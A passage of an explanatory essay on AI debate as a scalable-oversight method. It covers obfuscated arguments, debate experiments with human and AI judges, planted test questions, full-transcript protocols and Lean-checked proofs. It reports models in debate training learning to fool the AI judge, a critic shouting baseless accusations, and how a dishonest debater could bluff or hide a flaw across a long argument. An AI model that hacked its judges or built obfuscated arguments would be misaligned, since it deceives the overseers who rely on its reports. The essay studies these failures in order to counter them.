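Carro and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments with people, collecting 507 human verdicts across several set-ups. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).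 A weighted vote among several judges was the most accurate, at 65.3%.

This is encouraging for debate as a way to correct mistaken beliefs, but it is hardly relevant to telling obfuscated arguments from fragile honest ones. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge could read both sides' arguments in full. An argument that short can't contain a flaw that a strong opponent could not find. Guessing between two statements would give 50%, so 57.6% is much closer to chance than to the 90% that Barnes's group wanted.

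Results with AI judges were less consistent. When the experimenters did not give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only if the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. Below that level, a wrong verdict may only mean that the judge could not follow the debate, which researchers looking for obfuscated arguments would first have to rule out.

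Jiang and colleagues replaced debate with a cooperative discussion in which two AI experts who disagree try to find the exact point they disagree about, and either may switch to the other's answer. On 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two had started with the right answer, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after such a discussion, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two experts, and 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

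The judge had little influence on the outcome. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted what they had agreed on. The better expert in each pair was initially right on 64.6% of the questions, so a judge who always believed that expert would have done slightly better than the whole procedure.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They accept that their method would be as vulnerable as debate if the model were fundamentally dishonest. Two cooperative experts who knew that a conclusion was false would say so. The method therefore avoids the problem by assuming honesty, so the results cannot show how to recognize a dishonest argument.

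Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing deliberate deception. In two stress tests, they instructed an AI model to defend a wrong answer while a second model questioned it, and the second model rejected most of these defences. But no human took part, and a model told to defend a wrong answer will not necessarily build a long argument with a flaw that even it cannot find. In the main simulations, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some combinations of task and models but not others.

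### Training brings out a different weakness

Researchers have also begun to train stronger models through debate, as the original proposal envisioned. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solves a mathematics problem, a second criticizes the solution, and an AI judge decides whether the solution is right. The verdict serves as the training reward. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, whose ratings kept rising while the true accuracy of the solutions soon peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there, closing about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's ratings and training on the known answers.

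The critic learned to fool the judge as well. Some of its objections pointed to specific mistakes, but it also insisted in capital letters that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs this made accuracy collapse, so the team limited the length of the critic's visible output. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 training experiment on mathematics that also produced both higher accuracy and judge hacking. In that experiment, the critic learned to condemn correct solutions, and the judge rejected more and more of them, although the solutions continued to improve.

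A critic who condemns a correct solution is doing the same thing as a dishonest challenger who attacks a fragile honest argument. But here the judge gives in to pressure, even though a better judge could check the solutions to these competition problems. Better judges or stricter rules may fix this failure without helping a careful judge who has no way to check the critic's accusation.

Limiting how much the critic can say protects correct solutions from empty accusations, but it could also make it easier to get a flawed solution accepted. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a critic with less room to speak may be unable to present some substantive objections, so the judge misses subtle flaws.

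*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a way to study such pressures that takes less compute. To imitate some of the effects of training, the experimenters have a model produce several attempts and keep the one that does best with the judge. On coding, puzzle and formal-proof tasks, extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. However, improving the critic along with the solver brought no clear gain over improving the solver alone. This could be because the critic could already find most of the flaws worth finding, or because neither version of the critic could find the remaining ones. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

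### The missing dataset

In 2025 Irving hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested a debate about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can describe a different, valid proof, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wanted to learn how often honest debaters can find a robust argument in such a case.

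That would help test Barnes's suspicion about poor honest tactics, but not the confusion between the two kinds of argument, because both debaters can see the actual proof and know exactly where the false account departs from it. The tasks others have used to try out newer protocols don't seem to test that confusion either. In *When Debate Fails*, for example, Guan and Hou tried their version of prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers.

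A direct test would need long arguments for true conclusions and equally long ones for false conclusions, on questions where the experimenters know the answer. Independent experts would first have to look for the flaws, to confirm that they are hard to find. The verdicts would then show whether judges can tell the two kinds of argument apart. No such dataset seems to have appeared by late 2026.

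## Can a debater show that a flaw would have been found?

A judge could reject obfuscated arguments without finding the flaw if some recognizable feature distinguished them from honest ones. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano considered whether judges could recognize such arguments because they depart from the debater's real reasons, or because they are long and depend on many claims all being true. The discussion of their post added the possibility that an expert would find the argument oddly constructed. Honest arguments can also have all of these features.

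### Marks that honest arguments share

A debater who makes an obfuscated argument did not use that argument to reach its own view. It usually knows that the conclusion is false and built the argument afterwards. But an honest debater may also have to present an argument it never used, because a lay judge has no reason to trust an expert's shortcuts. The honest debater must either justify each shortcut or give a longer argument that avoids it.

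The indirect route also makes the argument longer, with more steps that must all hold, as in the honest tree for "Switch". A judge who rejected all such arguments would be safe from obfuscated ones, but would also reject many of the arguments that people need debate for.

An expert's suspicion is more specific. Barnes told Filan that she might notice a suspicious argument about mechanics because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces. For a block sliding down a curved, frictionless ramp, conservation of energy gives the speed at the bottom from the height alone. A debater who follows the forces along every part of the curve needs many more steps, and a physicist would wonder why the debater chose the longer method.

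But the challenger still has to justify the suspicion to the judge, since a dishonest challenger will call any argument fishy. In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, the researchers worried that this may be hard. The challenger's real reason might be that they have done a lot of physics problems, and one approach feels messy while another feels clean. A judge who has not done those problems cannot assess that feeling.

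Any sign of obfuscation that judges learned to penalize would also become less useful, since training would reward dishonest debaters for avoiding it. The recipe for building obfuscated arguments already requires subclaims that sound like ones an honest debater would make.

### A second debate, about the challenger

A reader of the 2020 post proposed that an honest debater who suspects obfuscation should start a debate about whether the debaters could find a flaw in the argument if it had one. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step.

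It works well for a primality test. Suppose the claimant says that N, a number with 2,048 binary digits, is composite because dividing 3<sup>N−1</sup> by N leaves a remainder other than 1. Either the theorem behind the test or the arithmetic could be wrong.

The theorem rests on a lemma. If N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, the numbers a, 2a, 3a, …, (N − 1)a leave the remainders 1 to N − 1 in some order. Anyone can check this for N = 7 and a = 3, where the remainders are 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. If the claimant had forgotten to require that N is prime, a mathematician would quickly find a counterexample, such as N = 6 and a = 2, where the remainders are 2, 4, 0, 2 and 4. The rest of the proof multiplies the numbers together and cancels the factors common to both sides.

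The arithmetic takes between about 2,000 and 4,000 multiplications, and a single mistake can spoil the result. But the challenger can easily do the same calculation and keep its own list of intermediate results. If the claimant's final remainder is wrong, the debaters compare their lists in the middle, then in the middle of whichever half contains the point where they diverge. They find the faulty multiplication after about twelve comparisons. If a challenger who wants to win names no faulty step, it has probably found that there isn't one.

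A claimant who says that N has no factor in any of a thousand intervals can't offer the judge this assurance. The challenger has no list of its own to compare with the claimant's, and nobody knows a quick way to make one. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes attributed the difference to debaters' mathematical concepts, which let them tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct but give them no idea which interval contains a factor.

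The judge can try small numbers and time the calculation to confirm that a flaw in the primality test would have been easy to find. In other cases, showing this may itself take a long, fragile argument.

### Expertise that comes from examples

The second debate stalls when debaters know something because they have seen many similar cases. Barnes told Filan that a model might acquire such knowledge by starting with a rule of thumb that seems reasonable. If the rule keeps working throughout training, training gradually strengthens it until it becomes an intuition.

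In principle, the debaters could argue about that history. The claimant would state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, the challenger would dispute one of the two figures, and they would divide that half again. Thirty rounds would narrow a billion examples to one. But an efficient model keeps the rule and discards the record of where it worked, so the challenger doesn't know which figure is wrong. The counting debate had the same problem, because the debaters knew the total but not the parts.

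Barnes thought models might do better than people here. People may throw away their reasoning only because keeping it has not been very useful to them, whereas debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly. But she still expected debate to need another component to draw out everything a model knows. Christiano had ideas for one, imitative generalization, which aims to let people supervise what a model has learned from patterns in data.

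### What the debaters would have to understand

In her 2025 comment, Barnes described two classes of hope for dealing with obfuscated arguments. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and sturdy argument. The other is that someone will design a protocol for determining whether the debaters could have found a flaw.

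Such a protocol would accept an argument whose structure matches the debaters' understanding closely enough that they can easily see which branch of the tree contains any flaw. The argument need not be the reason they hold their view. A mathematician may believe a theorem because it is in a textbook and still be able to spot a false lemma in its proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues help make this more exact with a definition. They ask whether a single strategy available to the debaters correctly answers every question in the argument tree, from the main claim down to the leaves. For example, a tree that splits each claim in two and is 20 levels deep has about a million leaves. If the claimant used such a tree to defend a false answer at the top, a challenger with that strategy could follow the error to a leaf by answering at most 40 questions, two at each level. In an obfuscated argument, the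 challenger can answer the question at the top but not enough of the questions below it.

Barnes's protocol would accept honest arguments that are fragile and far too long to check, provided the debaters can quickly tell which branch is at fault. The primality calculation is a small example. A large software change might be another, if both debaters know the code well enough to say which part would cause a given failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' existing protocol rejects such arguments unless the claimant can find a less fragile one.

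The protocol would still not help with other honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that every argument a human could follow might be so unwieldy that the model itself could not find an error in it. The debaters would then be right about the answer but could not have found a flaw if there were one, and an accurate protocol would show this. A model may also know things for which no human-understandable argument exists. Barnes therefore did not expect her protocol to fully achieve the aim of eliciting latent knowledge, a research programme that tries to get models to report everything they know.

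The protocol would also need debaters who understand the same things. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that their work assumes two similar models with access to the same heuristics. If the claimant is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to follow arguments that the challenger can't. The challenger's failure to find a flaw is then weak evidence that there isn't one, even if the claimant could have found one easily.

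Nobody has yet designed such a protocol. In October 2026 Li and colleagues still listed as an open question whether a protocol could go further by using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant. A sound argument contains no flaw, so a debate about it gives the challenger no opportunity to show that it could have found one. (Planted test questions are one attempt to create an opportunity of this kind.)

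A rough match between the argument and the debaters' understanding would not be enough. Suppose the argument has 20 forks and one flaw, and the challenger has the same chance at each fork of choosing the branch that leads to the flaw, regardless of what happened at the other forks. The judge starts at even odds on whether the argument is flawed, then learns that the challenger found nothing.

| Chance of choosing the faulty branch at each fork | Chance of reaching the flaw | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound |
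|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 50% |
| 90% | 12% | 53% |
| 99% | 82% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

A challenger who is right at nine forks out of ten has very good intuition for the subject, but their failure to find a flaw barely changes the judge's opinion of the argument. Repeated attempts would help if the challenger made different mistakes each time. Ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would find the flaw about 73% of the time. If the challenger had the same blind spot every time, the extra attempts would add nothing.

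### Can a liar spread the error thinly enough?

Barnes's other class of hope is that obfuscated arguments may be hard to build for most false claims, in which case debate would not need a new protocol. To build one, the claimant has to spread the error over so many leaves that none looks much worse than the rest. At each level, it needs subclaims that matter to the conclusion but that neither debater has a useful opinion about.

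Factoring makes a flaw easy to hide, because someone can know that a number is composite and still know almost nothing about its factors. Few subjects are like that. An engineer who knows that a bridge can't carry a certain lorry usually has some idea which part would fail. To hide the flaw from the engineer, the claimant would have to divide the argument so that this idea didn't help to find it. Difficulties like this may explain Barnes's doubts about her own recipe.

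Translation is a harder case. Barnes mentions an example of Christiano's in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translations. Its translation of a word depends on patterns across a huge number of sentences, so an honest debater may have no compact argument for it. But a dishonest debater has a problem too. If it says that the word for "bread" means "stone", it has to explain why people in other texts bake, slice and eat it. It could mistranslate those verbs as well, but then it would have to explain the other sentences they appear in. The debater may contradict itself long before its argument has a million leaves.

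The physics debates are evidence against this hope. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. An experimenter could learn more by trying to build one about a question that is easy to settle, such as whether a primality test is correct, and seeing what prevents it. If the obstacle turned out to be general, judges might be able to recognize subjects where it is missing and be more careful there.

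### Giving one side more computation

Brown-Cohen suspects that a weaker form of obfuscation is common, and has suggested a way to deal with it. This form arises whenever someone asks for the best of something. Suppose a claimant spends an hour looking for the shortest delivery route and presents the best one it found as the shortest possible, although it knows it might find a shorter one with another hour. A challenger who also has an hour may find nothing better, but would probably find a shorter route if it had ten hours.

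The judge could therefore hold the debate twice, giving the extra computation first to the challenger and then to the claimant. If the verdict changes, the claim's success depended on which debater had more computation. The verdict on a sound argument should stay the same, because more searching can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. This assumes that a dishonest challenger can't use the extra computation to become more persuasive instead.

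The verdict may also stay the same when the argument has a well-hidden flaw. If one step in a million is wrong, a challenger that can check 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 still has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Factoring large numbers is similar because, as Brown-Cohen put it, there is an extremely wide gap between having nothing and having a prime factor. To cover these cases, someone would have to show that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that a protocol can exploit.

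## Can planted test questions expose a debater who is bluffing?

The claimant in an obfuscated argument asserts things it doesn't know. If it says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor in any of a thousand intervals, it doesn't know whether that is true of the interval most likely to contain one. The challenger can't show which assertion is false but might be able to show that the claimant is bluffing. In June 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

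Brown-Cohen's model of debate allows three answers to a question: yes, no and "I don't know". The honest answer to whether a given interval contains a factor of RSA-2048 is "I don't know", but the claimant says "no factor here" every time. To expose this, the challenger makes up a similar question, secretly keeps the answer, and asks a copy of the claimant. Brown-Cohen calls this a trapdoor question because its maker has a way to get the answer that nobody else has.

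### Testing a claimant with a new number

In the factoring case, the procedure would go as follows.

1. The claimant argues that a large composite number x is prime by saying that no interval contains a factor.
2. The challenger picks two large primes at random and multiplies them to get a new number y.
3. It asks a fresh copy of the claimant, which has not seen the debate about x, whether y has a prime factor in a certain range.
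4. If the copy answers wrongly, the debate continues with that question, and the challenger wins by revealing the factors. If the copy answers correctly, the challenger has to return to the argument about x and dispute one of its steps.

With small numbers, the challenger might pick the primes 1,009 and 2,003, multiply them to get 2,021,027, and ask whether the product has a prime factor between 1,000 and 1,100. If the copy answers no, the challenger names 1,009 and the judge can check it with one division. That division is still easy for a computer when the primes have 300 digits each.

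The copy has to be fresh because a claimant already debating x would recognize a question about y as a test.

A copy that knows nothing could still guess. But the challenger knows both factors, so it can choose ranges for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. A guesser would then get ten questions right in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. After ten right answers, a judge who started at even odds would be 99.9% sure that the claimant wasn't guessing. Ten questions are enough for this however long the argument is, whereas a judge who checks steps at random needs more checks for a longer argument.

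The test could also keep honest arguments from being rejected just because they are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest claimants to be able to answer every subclaim if asked, and a claimant who can do this should pass. If a challenger with the same abilities then fails to name a false subclaim, that would be good evidence that the argument is sound.

### Questions that nobody can recognize as planted

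The method works only if the challenger can generate questions together with their answers and the claimant can't tell these questions from the ones that really come up in debates. If a challenger could always meet both conditions, Brown-Cohen's modified protocol would let it beat obfuscated arguments.

The challenger can easily fall just short of the second requirement. If it picks its primes in a slightly unusual way, the copy may notice and truthfully say that it doesn't know, while the claimant keeps bluffing about the real number.

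A planted question can also be too easy. Suppose the challenger picks two primes that are close together, 1,009 and 1,013. Their product, 1,022,117, is 4 less than 1,011². Since 4 is 2², the factors must be 1,011 − 2 and 1,011 + 2. This trick also works for enormous primes if they are close enough together, so a copy that knows the trick would pass the test without being able to factor x.

Factoring is a favourable case because the method for generating numbers like RSA-2048 is well known, and the challenger can use it too. Nobody has a similar method for generating the parts of a large software change. A challenger could put a bug into a function and ask the copy whether the function is correct, but deliberate bugs may not look like accidental ones. A model that is trained on many planted bugs could learn to tell the difference.

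### Two puzzles with a hash function

Some questions can't be planted. Brown-Cohen's example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a string of bits into a shorter string that looks random. Anyone can compute the output from the input, but there is supposed to be no better way to find an input that gives a particular output than trying one input after another.

Let h be such a function. Its input consists of two strings, x and w, of n bits each, and its output has n bits. The puzzle is to find, for a randomly chosen x, a string w such that

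h(x, w) = 00…0

For n = 256, this would take around 10<sup>77</sup> attempts. Bitcoin miners solve a much easier version, in which only part of the output has to be zeros.

A dishonest claimant could use this puzzle to build an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such arguments requires a fifty-fifty statement, and "x has a solution" is close to one. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible strings w, and each has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of working, so the probability that at least one works is about 63%. Neither debater can find out whether a particular x has a solution.

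To plant a question of this kind, the challenger needs an x and a w that solves it. If it picks x first, it has to solve the puzzle itself to find w. If it picks both strings at random, the output will almost certainly not be all zeros. Finding even one such pair is hard, so the challenger has no planted question to test the claimant with.

A small change makes planting easy. In the new puzzle, the solver receives two random strings, x and y, and has to find a w such that

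h(x, w) = y

The challenger now picks x and w at random and computes y = h(x, w). It hands over x and y and keeps w. This takes a single computation. Unlike in a real puzzle, y depends on x, but nobody can feasibly detect this without knowing w.

The two puzzles are about equally hard to solve, but only the second lets the challenger choose the output. The first requires an output of all zeros, so the challenger must search for an input that produces it. In the second, the challenger can start with the solution and use whatever output it produces.

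Brown-Cohen suggests that this freedom may be what makes planting possible, since other well-known cases share it. In one, the problem is to decide whether a large network contains a group of a certain size whose members are all linked to each other. The challenger can take a random network, choose a group and add any missing links. In another, the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. The challenger can choose the values first and then write conditions that they satisfy.

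But this freedom is not enough in general, because the challenger still has to choose its starting strings so that the finished question looks like a real one. Uniformly random strings work for the hash puzzle, but for other problems nobody knows how to choose x and w so that a debater can't tell the resulting questions from real ones.

### Short routes and long routes

One could try to avoid the difficulty by assuming that debates contain only questions challengers can plant. Brown-Cohen considered an assumption that would guarantee this and found that it requires too much of the debaters.

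Suppose a simple check decides whether a candidate w is a solution to a problem x. The challenger picks x and w by any method and runs the check. If w passes, the challenger asks whether x has any candidate that passes. If w fails, it asks whether x has any candidate that fails. The answer is yes in both cases, and the challenger has w as proof.

These questions would resemble real ones only if debates contained both versions of each question and neither version were vastly more common. The challenger can correct for moderate differences in frequency by discarding some of the questions it generates. But one version may be easy and the other intractable.

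Navigation software can quickly find whether a road network has a route between two towns that is at most 100 kilometres long and visits no town twice. Finding whether there is a route *longer* than 100 kilometres that visits no town twice is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If 20 towns all have direct roads to one another, there are already about 17 quadrillion routes between any two of them that visit no town twice.

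A claimant might know everything about short routes and use that knowledge in a sound argument. Under an assumption that guarantees challengers can plant questions, the challenger could reply with questions about long routes, which the claimant cannot answer. The assumption provides this guarantee only by requiring honest debaters to solve problems that nobody with limited computation can solve.

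### What if the copy says "I don't know"?

A reader of Brown-Cohen's post raised a more basic objection. The copy could say "I don't know" instead of lying about the new number, which would leave the challenger no false answer to expose.

The judge can't safely treat this reply as a confession. As the reader pointed out, a claimant might know the secret factors of x, perhaps because it multiplied the primes itself. A fresh copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of y and could behave differently. Its "I don't know" would be true, but it wouldn't show whether the claimant can answer questions about x.

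If claimants lost the debate whenever they declined to answer, the protocol would not be complete, because a dishonest challenger could defeat even an honest claimant by asking something harder. A claimant who can factor a 60-digit number would lose when asked to factor a 600-digit one. If claimants could decline without penalty, training would teach every bluffer to decline, and the protocol would not be sound.

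The researchers replied that the method would need a proof that the planted questions and the real ones are related in difficulty. With such a proof, if the copy kept saying "I don't know" to similar questions, this would be evidence that the claimant can't reliably answer the real one either. They did not have such a proof, and they did not know how to state the similarity assumption precisely in a way that seemed likely to be useful.

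A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a bluffer always declines planted questions, and the judge starts with even odds that the claimant is bluffing.

| Chance that a claimant who knows the real answers would decline | Judge's confidence, after the copy declines, that the claimant is bluffing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

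A single refusal to answer a planted question is nearly conclusive evidence of bluffing if the planted questions are no harder than the real ones, but very weak evidence if they are much harder. Asking more of them doesn't necessarily help, since a debater who finds one too hard will probably find the others too hard for the same reason.

The judge would usually have to trust someone else's estimate of how hard a question is. Factoring is an exception, because the length of the number and how people chose its primes are a reasonable guide to the difficulty. In physics or software, the debaters would have to argue about whether two questions are equally hard.

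### After 2024

In the same reply, the researchers said they already had a different protocol with better properties. That protocol, prover-estimator debate, doesn't use planted questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving published it in 2025, and UK AISI's alignment team relied on it in its May 2025 research agenda.

The institute also keeps a public list of problems for outside researchers. The part on debate protocols, in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, cites Brown-Cohen's 2024 work with Irving and then suggests ten problems, none of them about planted questions. One is to design a protocol that brings back counterarguments and cross-examination while still avoiding obfuscated arguments. Such a protocol would at least let the challenger question the claimant again.

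No later work seems to have supplied the missing proof or tried the method on AI models. An experiment on factoring would be fairly simple but would mostly confirm what cryptographers already know. A more informative experiment would have a model defend claims about software or physics, mix in planted questions that seem about as hard, and test whether the model's answers to them predict which of its original claims it could really support.

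Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, still listed the broader idea of using the claimant's computational limits against it among their open questions in October 2026, but did not propose a method.

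## Does writing out every step settle the matter?

A claimant can bluff only about steps that the rules let it leave unexplained. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which appeared in 2023 and at a conference in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the claimant explain all of them. The debate then has three moves:

1. The claimant writes a transcript of its whole argument, in steps small enough for a human to judge.
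2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and nothing else. If the step is right, the claimant wins. If it is wrong, the challenger wins.

Suppose the claimant adds up 10,000 invoices, writes down the running total after each one, and ends with a wrong figure. The challenger does the same addition and compares the two lists of totals. The claimant's total was correct just before the first difference, so the mistake must be in the next addition. The judge repeats that addition and sees the mistake. If all 10,000 totals are right, a dishonest challenger still has to name one, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

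Under these conditions, the judge can tell the two kinds of argument apart without estimating how likely a hidden flaw is. An obfuscated argument loses because the challenger can go through every step and find the bad one, while a fragile honest argument wins no matter how many steps have to be correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, while the number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation, because more computation can't make an incorrect addition correct.

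*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses Robert Moses to illustrate how an opponent can reduce the amount a judge has to read. Moses, a New York official, drafted laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases, which the legislators did not notice when they passed the laws. An equally skilled lawyer on the other side could read the whole bill and point to the phrase, and the judge would have to read only that passage.

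The guarantee depends on the challenger predicting correctly how people would judge each step, and on those people being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some set of questions. A dishonest claimant might then build its transcript out of steps that people wrongly accept, and pointing to one wouldn't help the challenger.

### When people disagree about a step

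People who check an addition will agree on the result, but they may disagree about whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw, a question from one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples. In a second version of the protocol, the claimant therefore states how likely a person is to see such a flaw, say 75%. If the challenger disputes that figure, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

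Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. The amount of work the protocol requires depends on K, an upper bound on how much errors in the individual judgements can grow by the time they reach the final answer. For an average of many ratings, K is about 1, because overstating every rating by one percentage point raises the average by one point. K is much larger for a conjunctive argument, in which every step must hold. If 1,000 independent steps each go from 100% to 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them hold falls to 37%, a drop about 630 times as large as the error in each step. This factor approaches 1,000 as the errors get smaller.

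The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. With a K of 1,000, it would be on the order of a million, all about one disputed step, when the whole argument has only 1,000 steps to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly find a real saving only if K is well below the square root of T. So when the steps are matters of opinion, fragile honest arguments are again the ones that debate can't handle cheaply. (The theorem is about growth rates. Taken literally, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements even when K is 1.)

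### The length of a full transcript

Even when people agree about every step, the debaters still have to write and check all of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that, under a standard assumption about computation, any AI computation can be replaced with steps that humans can judge, with only a polynomial increase in length. But a polynomial increase can be large, since squaring the length turns 1,000 steps into a million.

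In the earlier example, an AI system needed 1,000 steps of its own, and each took another 1,000 to explain. The table extends this to a third level, assuming that a step takes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and a model writes 100 tokens a second.

| Levels of explanation | Steps in the full transcript | Writing time | Steps in a debate that follows one path | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
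| 1 | 1,000 | 8 minutes | 1,000 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 1 million | 6 days | 2,000 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1 billion | 16 years | 3,000 | 25 minutes |

Many copies of the model could share the writing, but that would not reduce the total computation. The debate still saves the judge a lot of time, because they read only one step, while reading the whole million-step transcript at a minute per step would take a person about eight working years.

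The extra computation would continue after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate while the system is in use, without human judges, and trust the claimant's output as long as the challenger points out no flaw. Every answer would then need a full transcript, while a competitor's system could use its shortcuts and answer after 1,000 steps.

A debate that follows one path would avoid this, but it loses this advantage when the argument is obfuscated, because the challenger doesn't know which of the 1,000 shortcut steps to unfold. To be certain of finding the flaw, the challenger has to have them all unfolded, which produces the full million-step transcript.

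This is also why debaters with limited computation can't settle questions outside MA. If the judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could have written out and checked in full, then every such argument is already a proof of manageable length, which is what MA requires. Debate saves the human a great deal of reading, but it doesn't let the judge trust longer arguments.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post had suggested something similar to the full-transcript protocol, in which each debater first writes a detailed argument and the other can then quote any passage and call it unsupported. The researchers agreed that this works and said it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, and they had hoped to judge arguments exponentially longer than the debate.

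### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a lot of practice at writing out arguments in steps, and they still end up in the judge's position. Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem in homotopy theory, which studies shapes that can bend and stretch. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument that the theorem was false, but he couldn't show where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky later recalled that this left it unclear whether the mistake was in the proof or in Simpson's objection. He believed the proof was correct until 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of checking proofs by computer.

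A published proof skips steps that the author expects readers to fill in. A proof assistant such as Lean doesn't allow this. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules of logic. If one step is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof, so nobody has to guess where the flaw might be or find a challenger to look for it. Applying the rules requires no judgment, so doubt doesn't accumulate over a long chain of steps.

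The largest test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds would take about 24 working years. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one independent checker accepted the proof in just over three minutes and another in just under 28. The organizations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. No human yet fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

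If a proof had one bad line in 17 million, a checker that missed only that line would be useless, so the verifiers used several independently written programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

Writing out every step may also take less work in mathematics than the table above suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. Formalizing and verifying thus added about a fifth to the time, far less than a thousandfold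 increase. One reason is that mathematicians can cite Mathlib's theorems, which the kernel has already checked, without proving them again, though few other subjects have such a library.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. In an online discussion, members of the Lean community said that people who claim a proof get the familiar replies that they have changed the theorem's statement or are assuming extra axioms. They saw an advantage in fixing the target beforehand, in a file that the proof has to match.

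The Riemann proof had such a target. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier. The verifiers confirmed that Alpöge's files prove Mathlib's statement and use only Lean's three standard axioms. They also had to check that the proof did not assume the hypothesis. Nobody could read the original argument, which was fragile, but formalization lets a machine check all 17 million lines of the proof. The statement is tiny by comparison, so mathematicians can examine it directly.

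The formal statement can also be narrower than the claim in the paper. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n<sup>2.25</sup>, though many had expected an exponent close to 2. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean version of the lower bound covers only methods that never divide, while the paper allows division.

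Two researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed that an intermediate step in the paper would settle a question about computer circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not singled out this step and that the Lean version did not fully cover it. A reader who sees that a paper "has a Lean proof" still has to check which of its claims the proof covers.

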